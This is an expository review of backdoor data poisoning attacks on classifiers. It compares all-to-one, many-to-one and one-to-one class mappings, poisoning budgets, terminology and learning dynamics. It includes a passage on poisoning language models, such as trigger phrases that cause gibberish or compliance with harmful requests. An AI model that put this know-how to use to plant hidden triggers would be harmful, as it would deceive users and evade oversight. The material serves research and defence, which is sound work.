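# Why all-to-one backdoor attacks on classifiers are easier to mount than many-to-one or one-to-one attacks

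## How backdoor attacks work and how their class mappings differ

A backdoor attack causes a classifier to give the answer the attacker wants whenever its input contains a pattern the attacker chose, called a trigger. On other inputs, the classifier works normally. In the version researchers study most, the attacker alters a small part of the training data and never touches the model itself. The model learns the backdoor when someone else trains it on that data in the ordinary way.

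*Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (Gao, Doan and colleagues, 2020) gives two examples of the harm backdoor attacks can do. A driving system reads a stop sign with a Post-it note on it as an 80 km/h limit, and a face-recognition system identifies anyone wearing a certain pair of black-framed glasses as an administrator. The first attack has to work on only one kind of sign, while the second has to work on every face. In an all-to-one attack, like the one with the glasses, the trigger makes the model assign inputs of every class to a single class. Most research has concentrated on this type, as *Enhancing All-to-X Backdoor Attacks with Optimized Target Class Mapping* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2025) observes. *Temporal-Distributed Backdoor Attack Against Video Based Action Recognition* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023), which attacks video classifiers, chooses it for a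 practical reason. An attack on fewer classes might not supply enough altered training examples for the model to learn the link between trigger and label. Whether that reason holds depends on how training on altered examples creates a backdoor and on which classes the attack covers.

### How poisoned data produce a backdoor

An image classifier takes in pixel values and returns a probability for each class. It predicts the class with the highest probability. These probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which often number in the millions. To set them, the person training the model supplies labeled images. A loss function measures how far each prediction is from its label, and the training algorithm adjusts the parameters step by step to reduce the total loss over the training set. The algorithm has no information about the correct class except the label, so if an image of a cat is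 labeled "truck", predicting "truck" gives the lowest loss on that image.

A convenient example is CIFAR-10, a standard research dataset of 50,000 training and 10,000 test images. Each image is 32 by 32 pixels and belongs to one of ten equally large classes, which include bird, cat, dog, ship and truck. In *BackdoorBench*, a large comparison of attacks and defences, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a common type of network on the untouched data, and it classified 93.65% of the test images correctly.

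Suppose an attacker wants a classifier to label any image with a small white square on it as "truck". Wang and colleagues mount this kind of attack by putting a white square of 3 by 3 pixels on 5% of the training images (2,500 images) and changing their labels. Each altered image is called a poisoned sample. The square is the trigger, and it covers 9 of the image's 1,024 pixels. A trigger can also be a faint pattern over the whole image. *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers* (Truong, Jones and colleagues, 2020) covers both cases with one formula. Wherever the trigger falls, the new pixel equals (1 − α) times the old pixel plus α times the trigger's pixel. At α = 1 the trigger replaces that part of the image, and at α = 0.1 it only tints it.

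The victim now trains on the mixture in the usual way. The quantity that training reduces has two parts:

total loss = sum over clean samples of loss(prediction for the image, true label) + sum over poisoned samples of loss(prediction for the triggered image, attacker's label)

Clean cats far outnumber poisoned cats, so the model cannot lower its total loss by calling all cats trucks. Only the poisoned samples contain the white square, so the model can fit both groups by making its answer depend on the square. After training, it labels a new photograph of a cat "cat", but labels the same photograph "truck" when the square is added. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), who introduced this kind of poisoning in *BadNets*, found traces of the extra rule inside trained networks. In a backdoored classifier of handwritten digits, some filters in the first layer responded specifically to the trigger.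 They found no such filters in a backdoored traffic-sign detector, but three groups of neurons in its last convolutional layer became active only when the trigger was present.

The victim usually tests a new model on images held out from training. Gao and colleagues point out that accuracy on these images cannot reveal the backdoor, because none of them contains the trigger that activates it.

### How researchers measure an attack

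Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test images that the backdoored model classifies correctly. The attacker wants it to stay close to the accuracy of a model trained without the backdoor, since a noticeable drop would make the victim suspicious.

Attack success rate is the share of triggered test images that receive the attacker's label. It means little unless the researcher also states which classes the images came from. CIFAR-10 has ten classes with 1,000 test images each. Suppose an attack meant only to turn cats into trucks works on every cat and on nothing else. Its success rate is 100% measured on cats, but 11% measured on all 9,000 images that are not trucks. Including the target class in the test set inflates the rate, because a triggered truck that the model calls a truck counts as a success. Even a model with no backdoor would score nearly 10%. Truong and colleagues leave out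 the target class because they want to measure how often the trigger changes a prediction. Wu and colleagues also report robust accuracy, which is the share of triggered images that still receive their true label. Success rate and robust accuracy can sum to less than 100%, because the model may assign some triggered images to a wrong class other than the target.

Papers also measure the size of an attack differently. In their survey *Backdoor Learning*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2020) define the poisoning rate as the number of poisoned samples divided by the size of the whole training set. Truong and colleagues use "poison-rate" for a share of the target class alone. In their experiments on photographs of five kinds of flower, a poison-rate of 10% means between 67 and 98 poisoned images, depending on the target, or 1.7% to 2.5% of the training set. Reading this 10% in the survey's sense would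 overstate the attack by a factor of four to six. A smaller discrepancy comes from how poisoned samples enter the data. Gu and colleagues add triggered copies to the training set, which makes it larger, whereas Truong and colleagues replace images of the target class with poisoned ones, so every label stays as frequent as before.

The poisoning budget is the number of poisoned samples, so the same poisoning rate gives different budgets on datasets of different sizes. The lowest rate in *BackdoorBench*, 0.1%, is 50 images in CIFAR-10 and 100 in Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes and twice as many training images. Two attacks at the same rate on the same dataset have the same total budget, but they may take different numbers of samples from each source class.

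All the attacks described so far change labels, so someone inspecting the training data could notice cats labeled as trucks. A clean-label attack leaves every poisoned image with a label that looks correct, usually by putting the trigger only on images of the target class.

### Five mappings from true class to assigned label

Wang and colleagues write the attacker's class mapping as a function G(y), where y is the true class of a triggered image and G(y) is the label the attacker wants the model to give it. Let the classes run from 0 to K − 1 and let t be the target class. A source class is one whose images the attacker wants misclassified.

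- In an all-to-one attack, G(y) = t for every y. All K − 1 classes other than the target are source classes.
- In a many-to-one attack, G(y) = t for a chosen group of at least two source classes that leaves out at least one class besides the target. For the remaining classes G(y) = y, which means that the trigger should have no effect.
- In a one-to-one attack, G(y) = t for a single source class, and G(y) = y for the rest.
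- In a multi-target attack, one trigger sends different source classes to different targets.
- In an all-to-all attack every class is a target. The usual choice is G(y) = (y + 1) mod K, so that each class moves to the next and the last returns to the first.

The table applies these rules to five of the CIFAR-10 classes, renumbered from 0 to 4. Each cell gives the label the attacker wants the classifier to assign to a triggered image. Truck is the target in every attack that has a single target class. The source classes are cat and dog in the many-to-one attack and cat alone in the one-to-one attack.

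| True class | All-to-one | Many-to-one | One-to-one | Multi-target (two targets) | All-to-all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 bird | truck | bird | bird | truck | cat |
| 1 cat | truck | truck | truck | truck | dog |
| 2 dog | truck | truck | dog | truck | ship |
| 3 ship | truck | ship | ship | bird | truck |
| 4 truck | truck | truck | truck | bird | bird |

*Revealing Perceptible Backdoors, without the Training Set* (2019) notes that an attack on a classifier with K classes can have anywhere from 1 to K − 1 source classes. One-to-one attacks have one source class, all-to-one attacks have K − 1, and many-to-one attacks have any number in between. With ten classes and a fixed target, a many-to-one attack could use any of 501 different groups of source classes, so a result for cat and dog may not carry over to cat and ship, or to a group of eight.

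Poisoned images alone don't teach the model the unchanged entries in the many-to-one and one-to-one columns. An attacker who poisons only cats gives the model examples of cats with a white square but none of birds with one, so the model may well classify triggered birds as "truck" too. *Revealing Perceptible Backdoors, without the Training Set* calls this collateral damage. To prevent it, attackers can include cover samples, which are triggered images from the other classes with their correct labels. An all-to-one attack has no such entries to protect except the target class, where the trigger's label and the true label agree.

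### Conflicting names

Researchers use different terms for these mappings, and the most common conflict is over the word "many". Truong and colleagues call an attack "many-to-one" when every class except the target is a source class, which is the all-to-one attack in the table. The video study by Li and colleagues uses "many-to-one" for an attack on a small chosen set of source classes, such as a few words in a sign-language system. A success rate that Truong and colleagues report for "many-to-one" poisoning is therefore no evidence about the attack that Li and colleagues set aside as difficult.

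Other authors count triggers instead of source classes. Xue, Ni and colleagues (2022), in *Imperceptible and Multi-channel Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks*, describe an "N-to-One" attack with three triggers, one hidden in each colour channel of the image. The attack is meant to work only when all three are present. On CIFAR-10, it succeeded on about 90% of images with all three triggers and about 25% with any one alone. The same paper uses "One-to-One" for any attack with one trigger and one target, which also describes the standard all-to-one attack. In *M-to-N Backdoor Paradigm* (2022), M is also the number of triggers, and N is the number of target classes.

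A third group of definitions depends only on the target labels. In their survey, Li and colleagues call an attack all-to-one if all poisoned samples receive the same label, and all-to-all if they receive different ones. *Towards Unified Robustness Against Both Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks* (Niu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) makes nearly the same distinction. Taken literally, the survey's definition would include an attack that causes only cats to be classified as trucks under all-to-one, since all its poisoned samples are labeled "truck". This doesn't matter in a paper that never restricts the source classes, but it hides the difference between an attack that works on every class and one that works on only a few.

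The terms "source-agnostic" and "source-specific" describe that difference by what the trigger does at test time. *CASSOCK* (2022) defines a source-agnostic backdoor as one that works on triggered inputs from any class, and a source-specific backdoor as one that works only on inputs from classes the attacker chose. Gao and colleagues call these "class-agnostic" and "class-specific". *One-to-Multiple Clean-Label Image Camouflage (OmClic) based Backdoor Attack on Deep Learning* (2023) illustrates the source-specific kind with a pair of sunglasses. When person A wears them, the model identifies A as person D, but when person B wears them, it still identifies B correctly. All-to-one attacks are source-agnostic. Many-to-one and one-to-one attacks are source-specific if they work as planned.

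*BadPatches* (2025) defines source-specific and source-agnostic attacks by the classes from which the attacker draws the poisoned samples. If an attacker poisons only cat images but the trigger works on every animal and vehicle, the attack is source-specific under the *BadPatches* definition and source-agnostic under the *CASSOCK* one. The abbreviation SSBA is also ambiguous. The sunglasses paper uses it for source-specific attacks, while Wu and colleagues use it for an attack whose trigger pattern varies from image to image.

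### The first experiments, in BadNets

One-to-one mappings date from the earliest backdoor attacks. Gu and colleagues began with MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and used a single bright pixel or a small pattern in the corner of the image as the trigger. Without a backdoor, their network had an error rate of 0.50%. Their one-to-one attack, which they called "single target", relabelled triggered images of one digit as one other digit, and they tested all 90 possible pairs. The error on triggered images, measured against the attacker's label, never exceeded 0.09%, and the error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points.

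The all-to-all attack, which changed each triggered digit's label to the next digit, had an average error of 0.56% on triggered images and 0.48% on clean ones. The model has to recognise a digit before it can output the next one, so it is unsurprising that the two error rates are close. Neither digit experiment was all-to-one.

The traffic-sign attack was also one-to-one. A model that sorted signs into stop, speed-limit and warning signs learned to classify stop signs as speed-limit signs when they carried a sticker the size of a Post-it note. It misclassified 90.3% to 94.2% of stop signs with stickers this way, depending on the sticker. The model also misclassified a real stop sign near the researchers' office when it was photographed with a yellow Post-it note on it.

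These results show that a neural network can learn a one-to-one backdoor, but the conditions favored the attacker. Gu and colleagues assumed an attacker who controls the whole training process, and in some of the digit attacks they had to change the step size or batch size before training would converge, which someone who only supplies data cannot do. They also described the digit attack as succeeding with poisoned images at "only 10%" of the training data, a hundred times the lowest rate in *BackdoorBench*. For the one-to-one digit attacks, they did not separately report how the trigger affected the other eight digits, so the low error rates show that the network misclassified the chosen digit as intended, but not that the trigger left the classification of the others unchanged.

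## The argument from the number of poisoned samples

In the limitations section of their video study, Li and colleagues give two reasons for testing only all-to-one attacks. Video classifiers are hard to train because video is more complex than still images, and narrower attacks may leave too few poisoned samples to establish "a solid mapping" from the trigger to the target class. Li and colleagues still consider narrower attacks worth studying, and they expect a many-to-one attack to be more practical in sign-language translation, where an attacker can distort a message by changing only a few words.

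Without a comparison, the remark explains their choice of experiment and is not a finding. Spelled out, the reasoning goes like this:

1. A model learns a reliable backdoor only if its training data contain some minimum number of poisoned samples.
2. The attacker can poison only a limited share of each class.
3. An all-to-one attack draws poisoned samples from K − 1 classes, and a one-to-one attack draws them from one.
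4. A one-to-one attack may therefore fall below the minimum on a dataset where an all-to-one attack exceeds it.

The conclusion also depends on Li and colleagues' unstated assumption that both attacks need about the same number of samples. A one-to-one attack might need fewer because it has to work on only one kind of video, or more because it also has to leave predictions for the other classes unchanged.

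### How many samples one class can supply

Take a dataset of N training samples in K equally large classes. If the attacker poisons a share q of each of s source classes, then

poisoning budget = s × q × N / K

An all-to-one attack has s = K − 1, so it gets K − 1 times as many poisoned samples as a one-to-one attack. Whether the one-to-one attack has enough poisoned samples depends on q and on N / K, the size of a single class.

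Li and colleagues set q at 20%. One of their datasets, UCF-101, has 13,320 short clips of 101 human actions, or about 132 clips per action. Twenty percent of one class is about 26 clips, or 0.2% of the dataset, while 20% of all 100 classes other than the target is about 2,600 clips.

These counts are somewhat too high, because the attacker poisons only the clips used for training. According to *UCF101* (2012), which introduced the dataset, each class consists of 25 groups of four to seven clips. The recommended splits, described in *Review of Action Recognition and Detection Methods* (2016), put 18 groups in the training set and seven in the test set, so that clips from one group never appear in both. In TensorFlow's copy of the dataset, the first of these splits has 9,537 training clips and 3,783 test clips. An average class then has 94 training clips, so poisoning 20% of them gives a one-to-one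 attack 19 poisoned clips, while the all-to-one attack gets about 1,889. Because 18 groups can hold from 72 to 126 clips, the one-to-one attack would have between 14 and 25 poisoned clips, depending on the action.

In CIFAR-10, by contrast, each class has 5,000 training images, so 20% of one class is 1,000 images and 20% of nine classes is 9,000. A one-to-one attacker has more than 50 times as many poisoned samples as on UCF-101. The lowest poisoning rate in *BackdoorBench* amounts to 50 images, only 1% of a single class. A shortage of samples is thus a plausible worry for datasets with small classes, including the other two in the video study. HMDB-51 has 7,000 clips of 51 actions, and the Greek Sign Language dataset has 40,785 recordings of 310 signs. In both, 20% of an average class is 26 or 27 samples, and fewer once test data is set aside. An attack on five signs would have about 130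 poisoned samples before that split.

The results of Li and colleagues suggest that 19 clips, or 20% of one class, could be too few. They poisoned 1% of the UCF-101 training data, about 95 clips, in an all-to-one attack. The attack had a success rate of around 80% on one network, but the other networks hardly learned the backdoor. However, the 95 clips were spread over a hundred different actions, so the experiment doesn't show how well a model would learn from 95 clips, or 19, of the same action.

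### Three ways to fix the budget

The all-to-one attack has K − 1 times as many poisoned samples as the one-to-one attack only because the same share of each source class is poisoned. A researcher could instead fix the poisoned share of the whole training set, or the number of poisoned samples. The table shows all three calculations for the UCF-101 training set, with a many-to-one attack on five classes for comparison.

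| What stays fixed | All-to-one (100 source classes) | Many-to-one (5 source classes) | One-to-one (1 source class) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of each source class | 1,889 clips, 19 per class | 94 clips, 19 per class | 19 clips |
| 1% of the training set | 95 clips, about 1 per class | 95 clips, 19 per class | 95 clips |
| 50 clips | 50 clips, 1 from every second class | 50 clips, 10 per class | 50 clips |

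In the last two rows, every attack has the same total, so the number of samples gives the all-to-one attack no advantage. Equal totals could even favor the one-to-one attack, since the model trains on 95 examples of the one action that matters instead of one example of each action.

The size of the source class, however, limits how far an attacker can concentrate the samples. An average class in UCF-101 has 94 training clips, so a one-to-one attack that relabels existing clips would use up an entire class to reach 1% of the training set. The model would then have no correctly labeled clips of that action to learn from, and the victim would soon notice that it could not recognise the action. In *Look, Listen, and Attack*, Hammoud, Liu and colleagues (2023) poisoned 10% of the dataset in their all-to-one attacks on UCF-101. A one-to-one attack at that rate would need 954 clips, ten times as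 many as an average class contains. Even in CIFAR-10, 10% of the training set is a whole class. At rates this high, comparing attacks with equal numbers of poisoned samples makes sense only if the attacker can add new samples or triggered copies.

The 20% in the study by Li and colleagues is a share of each class, so they poisoned about twice as many clips as Hammoud and colleagues. Some authors calculate the poisoning rate from different totals within a single paper. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) measures clean-label attacks by the share of the target class they poison, and sets that share at 50% because two such attacks succeeded only 48.18% and 1.78% of the time at 10%. In a balanced dataset with ten classes, half of the target class is 5% of the data.

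*Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies* (2025) describes an attack on a model that learns to act by imitating an expert. The attacker adds a small red square to 5% of the images for which the expert's action was "gas". Nearly half of all the images had that action, so the poisoned images made up 2.31% of the dataset. This gave the attacker almost complete control over when the model chose "gas". A single class provided enough images to poison here because it made up so much of the data.

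Truong and colleagues also used poisoning budgets that did not depend on the number of source classes, yet found all-to-one attacks more successful than one-to-one attacks. A shortage of poisoned samples therefore cannot be the whole explanation.

### Whether a backdoor needs a minimum number of samples

Several experiments support the idea of a minimum. *CIS-BA* (2025), which attacks object detectors, gives the same reason as Li and colleagues: at a low poisoning rate, the model may not encounter the trigger often enough to learn it. In its experiments the success rate rose with the poisoning rate and levelled off above 0.9%. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) found a much sharper threshold when fine-tuning a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. With 15 poisoned examples the attack worked just often enough to distinguish it from chance. With 19 it worked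 about half the time, and with 23 more than 90% of the time. The 23 examples were 4.2% of a training set of about 550. If a video classifier had a threshold this sharp, a one-to-one attack could easily have too few poisoned samples to reach it.

But the minimum is not a fixed property of a model, and a simple case shows why. Suppose a classifier with two classes computes a score f · x for each input x, where f is a list of weights, and predicts the target class if the score is positive. Training chooses f to minimise

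½‖f‖² + C × sum over samples of max(0, 1 − y (f · x))

Here y is +1 for samples labeled as the target class and −1 for the rest, and C determines how heavily errors count against the first term, which keeps the weights small. The attacker adds m copies of a sample that consists of the trigger pattern alone, labeled +1. Let r be the pattern's length as a vector, n the number of clean samples and R the length of the longest one. Let τ be the largest overlap between the pattern and any clean sample, measured as the absolute value of the cosine of the angle between them. Training is then certain to give the pattern a score of at least 1 if

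m ≥ 1 / (C r²) + n τ R / r

As long as the pattern's score is below 1, each copy adds C r² to it, and each clean sample subtracts at most C τ R r. When the condition holds, the copies outweigh the clean samples by enough to raise the score to 1. If clean inputs have scores between −B and B, the attacker can then make any input's score positive by adding slightly more than B times the pattern to it.

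When the clean data have no overlap with the pattern, τ is zero and the second term disappears. A single poisoned sample is then enough if r is at least 1/√C. With C = 1, one sample is enough when r = 1, but a pattern half as strong takes four. When the pattern overlaps with the clean data, the number of poisoned samples that guarantees success grows in proportion to n, so in this worst case the attacker needs a fixed share of the data.

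The result depends on strong assumptions. The attacker has to know enough about the data and the training settings to choose r, and the poisoned sample is a bare pattern, not a normal image with a small square on it. With only two classes, there is also only one possible source class, so the all-to-one and one-to-one attacks are the same. The calculation rules out a universal minimum number of poisoned samples, but it can't show which mapping needs more.

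*Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion in a more general setting. An attack's success depends jointly on the share of poisoned data, the direction and size of the trigger, and the distribution of the clean data. If the clean data never vary in some direction, a trigger in that direction can be arbitrarily small and still work.

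*Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021) defines "memorization capacity" as the number of extra, irrelevant sets of inputs a type of model can memorise while still classifying normal data correctly. If the capacity for triggered inputs is zero, the attack cannot succeed however much data the attacker poisons. If it is at least k, the attacker can plant k backdoors with different triggers at once.

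Experiments also show that the trigger matters as much as the number of poisoned samples. In *RPP* (2026), a poisoning rate of 0.3% was enough for a success rate above 95% on datasets with very uneven class sizes. With a weaker trigger at the same rate, every attack tested there performed poorly. Adding samples does not always help either, since a higher poisoning rate left the success rate nearly unchanged for one of the attacks on object detectors in *BadDet+* (2026).

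Some attacks work with very little poisoned data. *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (2021), which attacks models that learn from images paired with text, reports a 50% success rate with one poisoned sample in ten thousand. That share is a twentieth of what one UCF-101 class supplies at a 20% poisoning rate. In absolute numbers, the closest comparison is a face classifier in *One-to-Multiple Clean-Label Image Camouflage (OmClic) based Backdoor Attack on Deep Learning*. Its training set had 4,921 photographs of 60 people, and the attack used one poisoned image from each of 59 people. When only 30 people supplied an image, or 0.61% of the data, the attack still succeeded 95.4% of the time. So an all-to-one attack can succeed with about as many samples as one video class supplies, and it doesn't need samples from every source class. This result doesn't show what 30 images of the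 same person would achieve.

These results leave open whether the minimum is a number of poisoned samples or a share of the training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this directly in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave larger models proportionally more text. The poisoned documents taught a model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, which made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest models and 0.00016% for the largest. It failed with 100 documents.

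The same pattern held for other behaviors. Souly and colleagues also taught a model to switch from English to German after a trigger. At poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5%, success depended mainly on how many poisoned samples the model had seen. They also fine-tuned a model to comply with harmful requests only when the trigger was present, and raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 samples made little difference. The main exception was that packing many poisoned samples into the same training batch raised the number needed. They suspect that the model has to take a certain number of successive update steps on poisoned data, and a batch with many poisoned samples uses them all in one step.

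These findings support the first step of the argument, since 100 poisoned documents were too few and 250 were enough. They also suggest that the number of poisoned clips in UCF-101 (19) matters, rather than their share of the training data (0.2%). If the minimum number is roughly constant, the difficulty should shrink as datasets grow. A dataset with the same 101 actions but five times as many clips would supply about 95 poisoned clips from 20% of one class, as many as the all-to-one attack had at 1%. However, the findings may not transfer from language models to video classifiers. Souly and colleagues studied a narrow set of backdoors, none of which involved source classes, and they leave open whether more complex behaviors need more poisoned data. A backdoor that has to work on one class and stay inactive on a hundred others may well need more.

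### Whether the attacker has to stop at a fixed share of each class

The second step of the argument fits poorly with the attacker that Li and colleagues describe. That attacker collects valid samples from every class except the target and inserts poisoned versions of them into the training set, so the number of samples need not depend on the size of a class in the victim's data. Li and colleagues also criticise an earlier video attack for assuming that the attacker has access to the clean training set. The 20% is a setting in their experiments, where they made poisoned samples from the benchmark's own clips.

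An attacker who can collect videos of a hundred actions can usually collect more videos of one. To match the all-to-one attack at 1%, a one-to-one attacker would need 95 clips of the same action, which is manageable for a common sport or musical instrument. Matching the 1,889 clips of the main experiments would take far more work and would leave the training set with twenty triggered clips of that action for every clean one. The target class would grow from about 94 clips to almost 2,000, just as it would in an all-to-one attack that adds the same number of clips.

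Some attackers do face this limit. A contractor who labels a random fifth of a company's videos handles about a fifth of each class, and cannot get more samples of one action without adding outside material. Samples are also scarce when a class is rare. Recordings of a particular word in Greek Sign Language are much harder to find than videos of people playing the guitar, and making new ones requires someone who can sign. The shortage is therefore most likely in sign-language translation, the application for which Li and colleagues consider many-to-one attacks more practical.

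## What the classifier has to learn under each mapping

Even with plenty of poisoned samples, an all-to-one attack might succeed more often because its rule is simpler. The classifier only has to learn "trigger means truck" and can ignore the rest of the image. Under other mappings, the right response to a triggered image depends on both the trigger and the true class. Wang and colleagues use this to explain why attacks with several targets have low success rates. *Demon in the Variant* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) makes a similar point about source-specific attacks, where the model has to check for both the trigger and the content of particular classes.

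If the simplicity of the mapping matters, all-to-one attacks should keep an advantage when every attack has the same number of poisoned samples, though a short calculation suggests that this advantage is mainly over attacks with several targets. An attack with one source class and one target can be just as simple if the attacker doesn't mind the trigger working on other classes too.

### A trigger with the same effect on every image

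A classifier calculates its probabilities from one score per class, called a logit and written z below. The higher a class's logit, the higher its probability:

probability of class k = e^(z_k) / (sum of e^(z_j) over all classes j)

Suppose an idealised classifier gives a clean image of class y a logit of m > 0 for class y and 0 for every other class. The trigger adds the same vector v to the logits, whatever the image shows.

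In an all-to-one attack, the target's logit has to exceed the true class's logit on every triggered image from another class. Suppose a clean image has a logit of m for its true class and 0 for every other class, and the trigger adds a to the logit for "truck" and changes nothing else. A triggered cat image then has a logit of m for "cat" and a for "truck", so the attack works if a > m. The same value of a works for birds, dogs and ships.

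A one-to-one attack has to make the classifier label triggered cats as trucks but still label triggered birds as birds. Adding a fixed vector to the logits can do this too, if the vector raises the logit for "truck" by a and lowers the logit for "cat" by b. A triggered cat then has a logit of m − b for "cat" and a for "truck", so it is classified as a truck if a + b > m. A triggered bird has a logit of m for "bird" and a for "truck", so it is still classified as a bird if a < m. If m = 4, then a = b = 3 meets both conditions. A many-to-one attack works the same way, except that the trigger lowers the logit of every source class by b.

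A trigger that adds the same vector to every input's logits cannot send different classes to different targets. If it is meant to turn cats into trucks and ships into birds, it must add more to "truck" than to "bird" for cats, because a clean cat has a logit of 0 for both. For ships it must add more to "bird" than to "truck", and one vector cannot do both. The condition is even stricter when a target class is also a source class, since turning birds into trucks requires the trigger to add over m more to "truck" than to "bird".

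The usual all-to-all attack is also impossible. It needs v_(y+1) > v_y + m for every class y, with the last class mapped to the first. When all K inequalities are added, the entries of v cancel and leave 0 > Km, which is false. *Revealing Perceptible Backdoors, without the Training Set* describes an all-to-all attack as K one-to-one attacks that share a trigger. In this model, each of them would work alone, but all K can't work at once.

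| Mapping | Condition on the fixed vector | Possible? |
|---|---|---|
| All-to-one | a > m | Yes |
| One-to-one or many-to-one, other classes unaffected | a + b > m and a < m | Yes |
| Two or more targets | v₁ > v₂ and v₂ > v₁ | No |
| Cyclic all-to-all | Km < 0 | No |

When a backdoor has several target classes, the trigger's effect has to depend on the image's original class. A network can achieve this with a unit that computes max(0, T + C − 1), where T is 1 if the trigger is present and C is 1 if the image shows a cat. The unit outputs 1 for a triggered cat and 0 for anything else, so the network can use it to raise the "truck" score for triggered cats without affecting ships. Neural networks contain many units of this kind, so they can represent the rule. But the unit only works once the network can compute C, so the network has to learn to recognise cats first.

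### How strong the trigger has to be

Take m = 4 and K = 10. When the classifier trains on a poisoned sample, the usual loss function pushes the target's logit up and the other logits down by the same total amount. Most of the downward push falls on the class that the model currently predicts. To keep the calculation simple, assume that all of it falls on the source classes, in equal shares. If an attack has s source classes and the trigger raises the target by a, it lowers each source class by a / s. The source classes then flip to the target when

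a > m × s / (s + 1)

A one-to-one attack flips its source class at a = 2, compared with about 3.3 for an attack on five classes and 3.6 for an all-to-one attack. By this measure the one-to-one attack is the easiest, because the whole downward push falls on one class.

Classes outside the attack begin to flip at a = 4. In a one-to-one attack, a poisoned cat then has a logit of 4 for "truck" and 0 for every other class, which gives "truck" a probability of about 0.86. The loss on the poisoned cats can still fall, so training keeps strengthening the trigger. A probability of 0.99 requires a to be about 6.7, at which point the model also classifies triggered birds and ships as trucks. Unless cover samples prevent this, the one-to-one attack becomes close to an all-to-one attack. It is no harder to carry out, but it also affects classes the attacker did not target.

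Experiments support this. *L-RED* (2020) describes attacks on CIFAR-10 with one, three and nine source classes, with ten attacks of each kind for every trigger pattern. Success rates on images from the source classes were uniformly high, and clean accuracy hardly changed. Tang and colleagues poisoned 200 images of a single class in GTSRB, a dataset of 43 kinds of traffic sign. Those images made up 0.5% of the training set, and the trigger worked on 99.6% of test images from that class.

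Tang and colleagues also pasted the trigger onto random images that belonged to none of the 43 classes, and the model assigned 98.7% of them to the target. It had learned to associate the trigger itself with the target, even though every poisoned image came from one class. However, this test is weak evidence of the trigger's strength, because in the toy model an image of no particular class has a logit of 0 for every class, so even a very weak trigger decides the prediction. On ordinary signs from all classes, the trigger worked 54.6% of the time.

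Cover samples make the task harder because they force a to stay below 4, which keeps the probability of "truck" for a triggered cat below 0.88, however far the trigger lowers "cat". At a = 3, the model can assign at most about 0.71 to "truck" on a triggered cat and 0.67 to "bird" on a triggered bird. A fixed vector therefore gets every label right, but without much confidence. The network can reduce its loss further by making the trigger's effect depend on the class, as it must with several targets.

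### How closely real networks fit the model

The idea of a fixed vector has some support. *TrojanZoo* (2020) describes a backdoor as a shift in a network's features, the internal values from which it computes its logits. The last stage of the network is often a single, almost linear layer. If the trigger shifts the features by the same amount on every image, such a layer adds the same vector to the logits each time.

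Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Orthogonality and Linearity of Backdoor Attacks*, measured how linear backdoors are in trained networks. They identified the neurons most involved in the backdoor, added random noise to their inputs and scored how well a linear relationship predicted the change in their outputs, with 1 being a perfect fit. The small patch used in BadNets scored 0.99 and a network without a backdoor 0.47. WaNet, which slightly warps the whole image, scored 0.82, so a fixed vector describes patch triggers better than it describes warping. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) summarises their theoretical argument as claiming that a network with a near-perfect backdoor implements it through an affine map. Such a map multiplies its input by fixed weights and adds constants, so adding a given pattern changes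 the output by the same amount on every image.

Zhang and colleagues also measured the angle between the parameter changes that would reduce the loss on poisoned images and those that would reduce it on clean images. A large angle means that learning one task barely affects the other. For an ordinary patch attack, the angle was about 79 degrees. When they trained the network to ignore the trigger on every class except one, the angle fell to between 47 and 50 degrees. They attribute the drop to features that the backdoor now shares with normal classification, as one would expect if the network has to recognise the source class.

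These restrained one-to-one attacks still succeeded on 89% to 96% of images from the source class, compared with nearly 100% for all-to-one attacks with the same kinds of trigger. All three triggers were least effective when the source class was cat and the target was frog. Zhang and colleagues assume the attacker fully controls training, so an attacker who can only supply data might have less success.

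The toy model leaves out several properties of real images. Images of the same class have different logits, and an image of a cat usually has a higher logit for "dog" than for "truck". A faint trigger may be hard to detect on some images, and its effect can vary with the background. The model also treats the trigger's strength as a number that training can raise freely, so it gives no estimate of how many poisoned samples an attack needs.

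A simple rule doesn't have to leave an obvious trace inside the network. Researchers often call a backdoor a "shortcut" and expect poisoned samples to form a separate cluster among the network's features, but *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) cites two attacks, Adaptive-Blend and Adaptive-Patch, that Qi and colleagues designed as counterexamples.

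### How quickly the model learns the backdoor

A network that can ignore the rest of the image should learn the backdoor early in training. Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) found this in *Anti-Backdoor Learning*. They poisoned 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images with each of nine attacks and tracked the average loss on clean and poisoned images separately. The loss fell much faster on poisoned images for all nine attacks, and for six it was almost zero after two epochs (passes through the training data). It fell faster for more successful attacks.

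Zhang and colleagues saw the same pattern with a different network. After 10 of 100 epochs, each of the 13 attacks for which they report figures already had a success rate of at least 93%, while the networks classified only 68% to 82% of clean images correctly. Clean accuracy eventually reached 90% to 94%. In a separate test, they trained a network on poisoned data for 10 epochs and then on clean data alone for another 100, and the backdoor still worked on every triggered image.

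*Anti-Backdoor Learning* presents fast learning of poisoned samples as a basic feature of backdoor attacks, but it assumes each backdoor has one target class. Wang and colleagues varied the number of targets on CIFAR-10. The loss on poisoned samples dropped rapidly only when there was a single target. With ten targets, it was higher than the loss on clean samples. Fast learning is therefore not a reliable sign of a backdoor, which is a problem for defences that look for samples the model learns unusually early.

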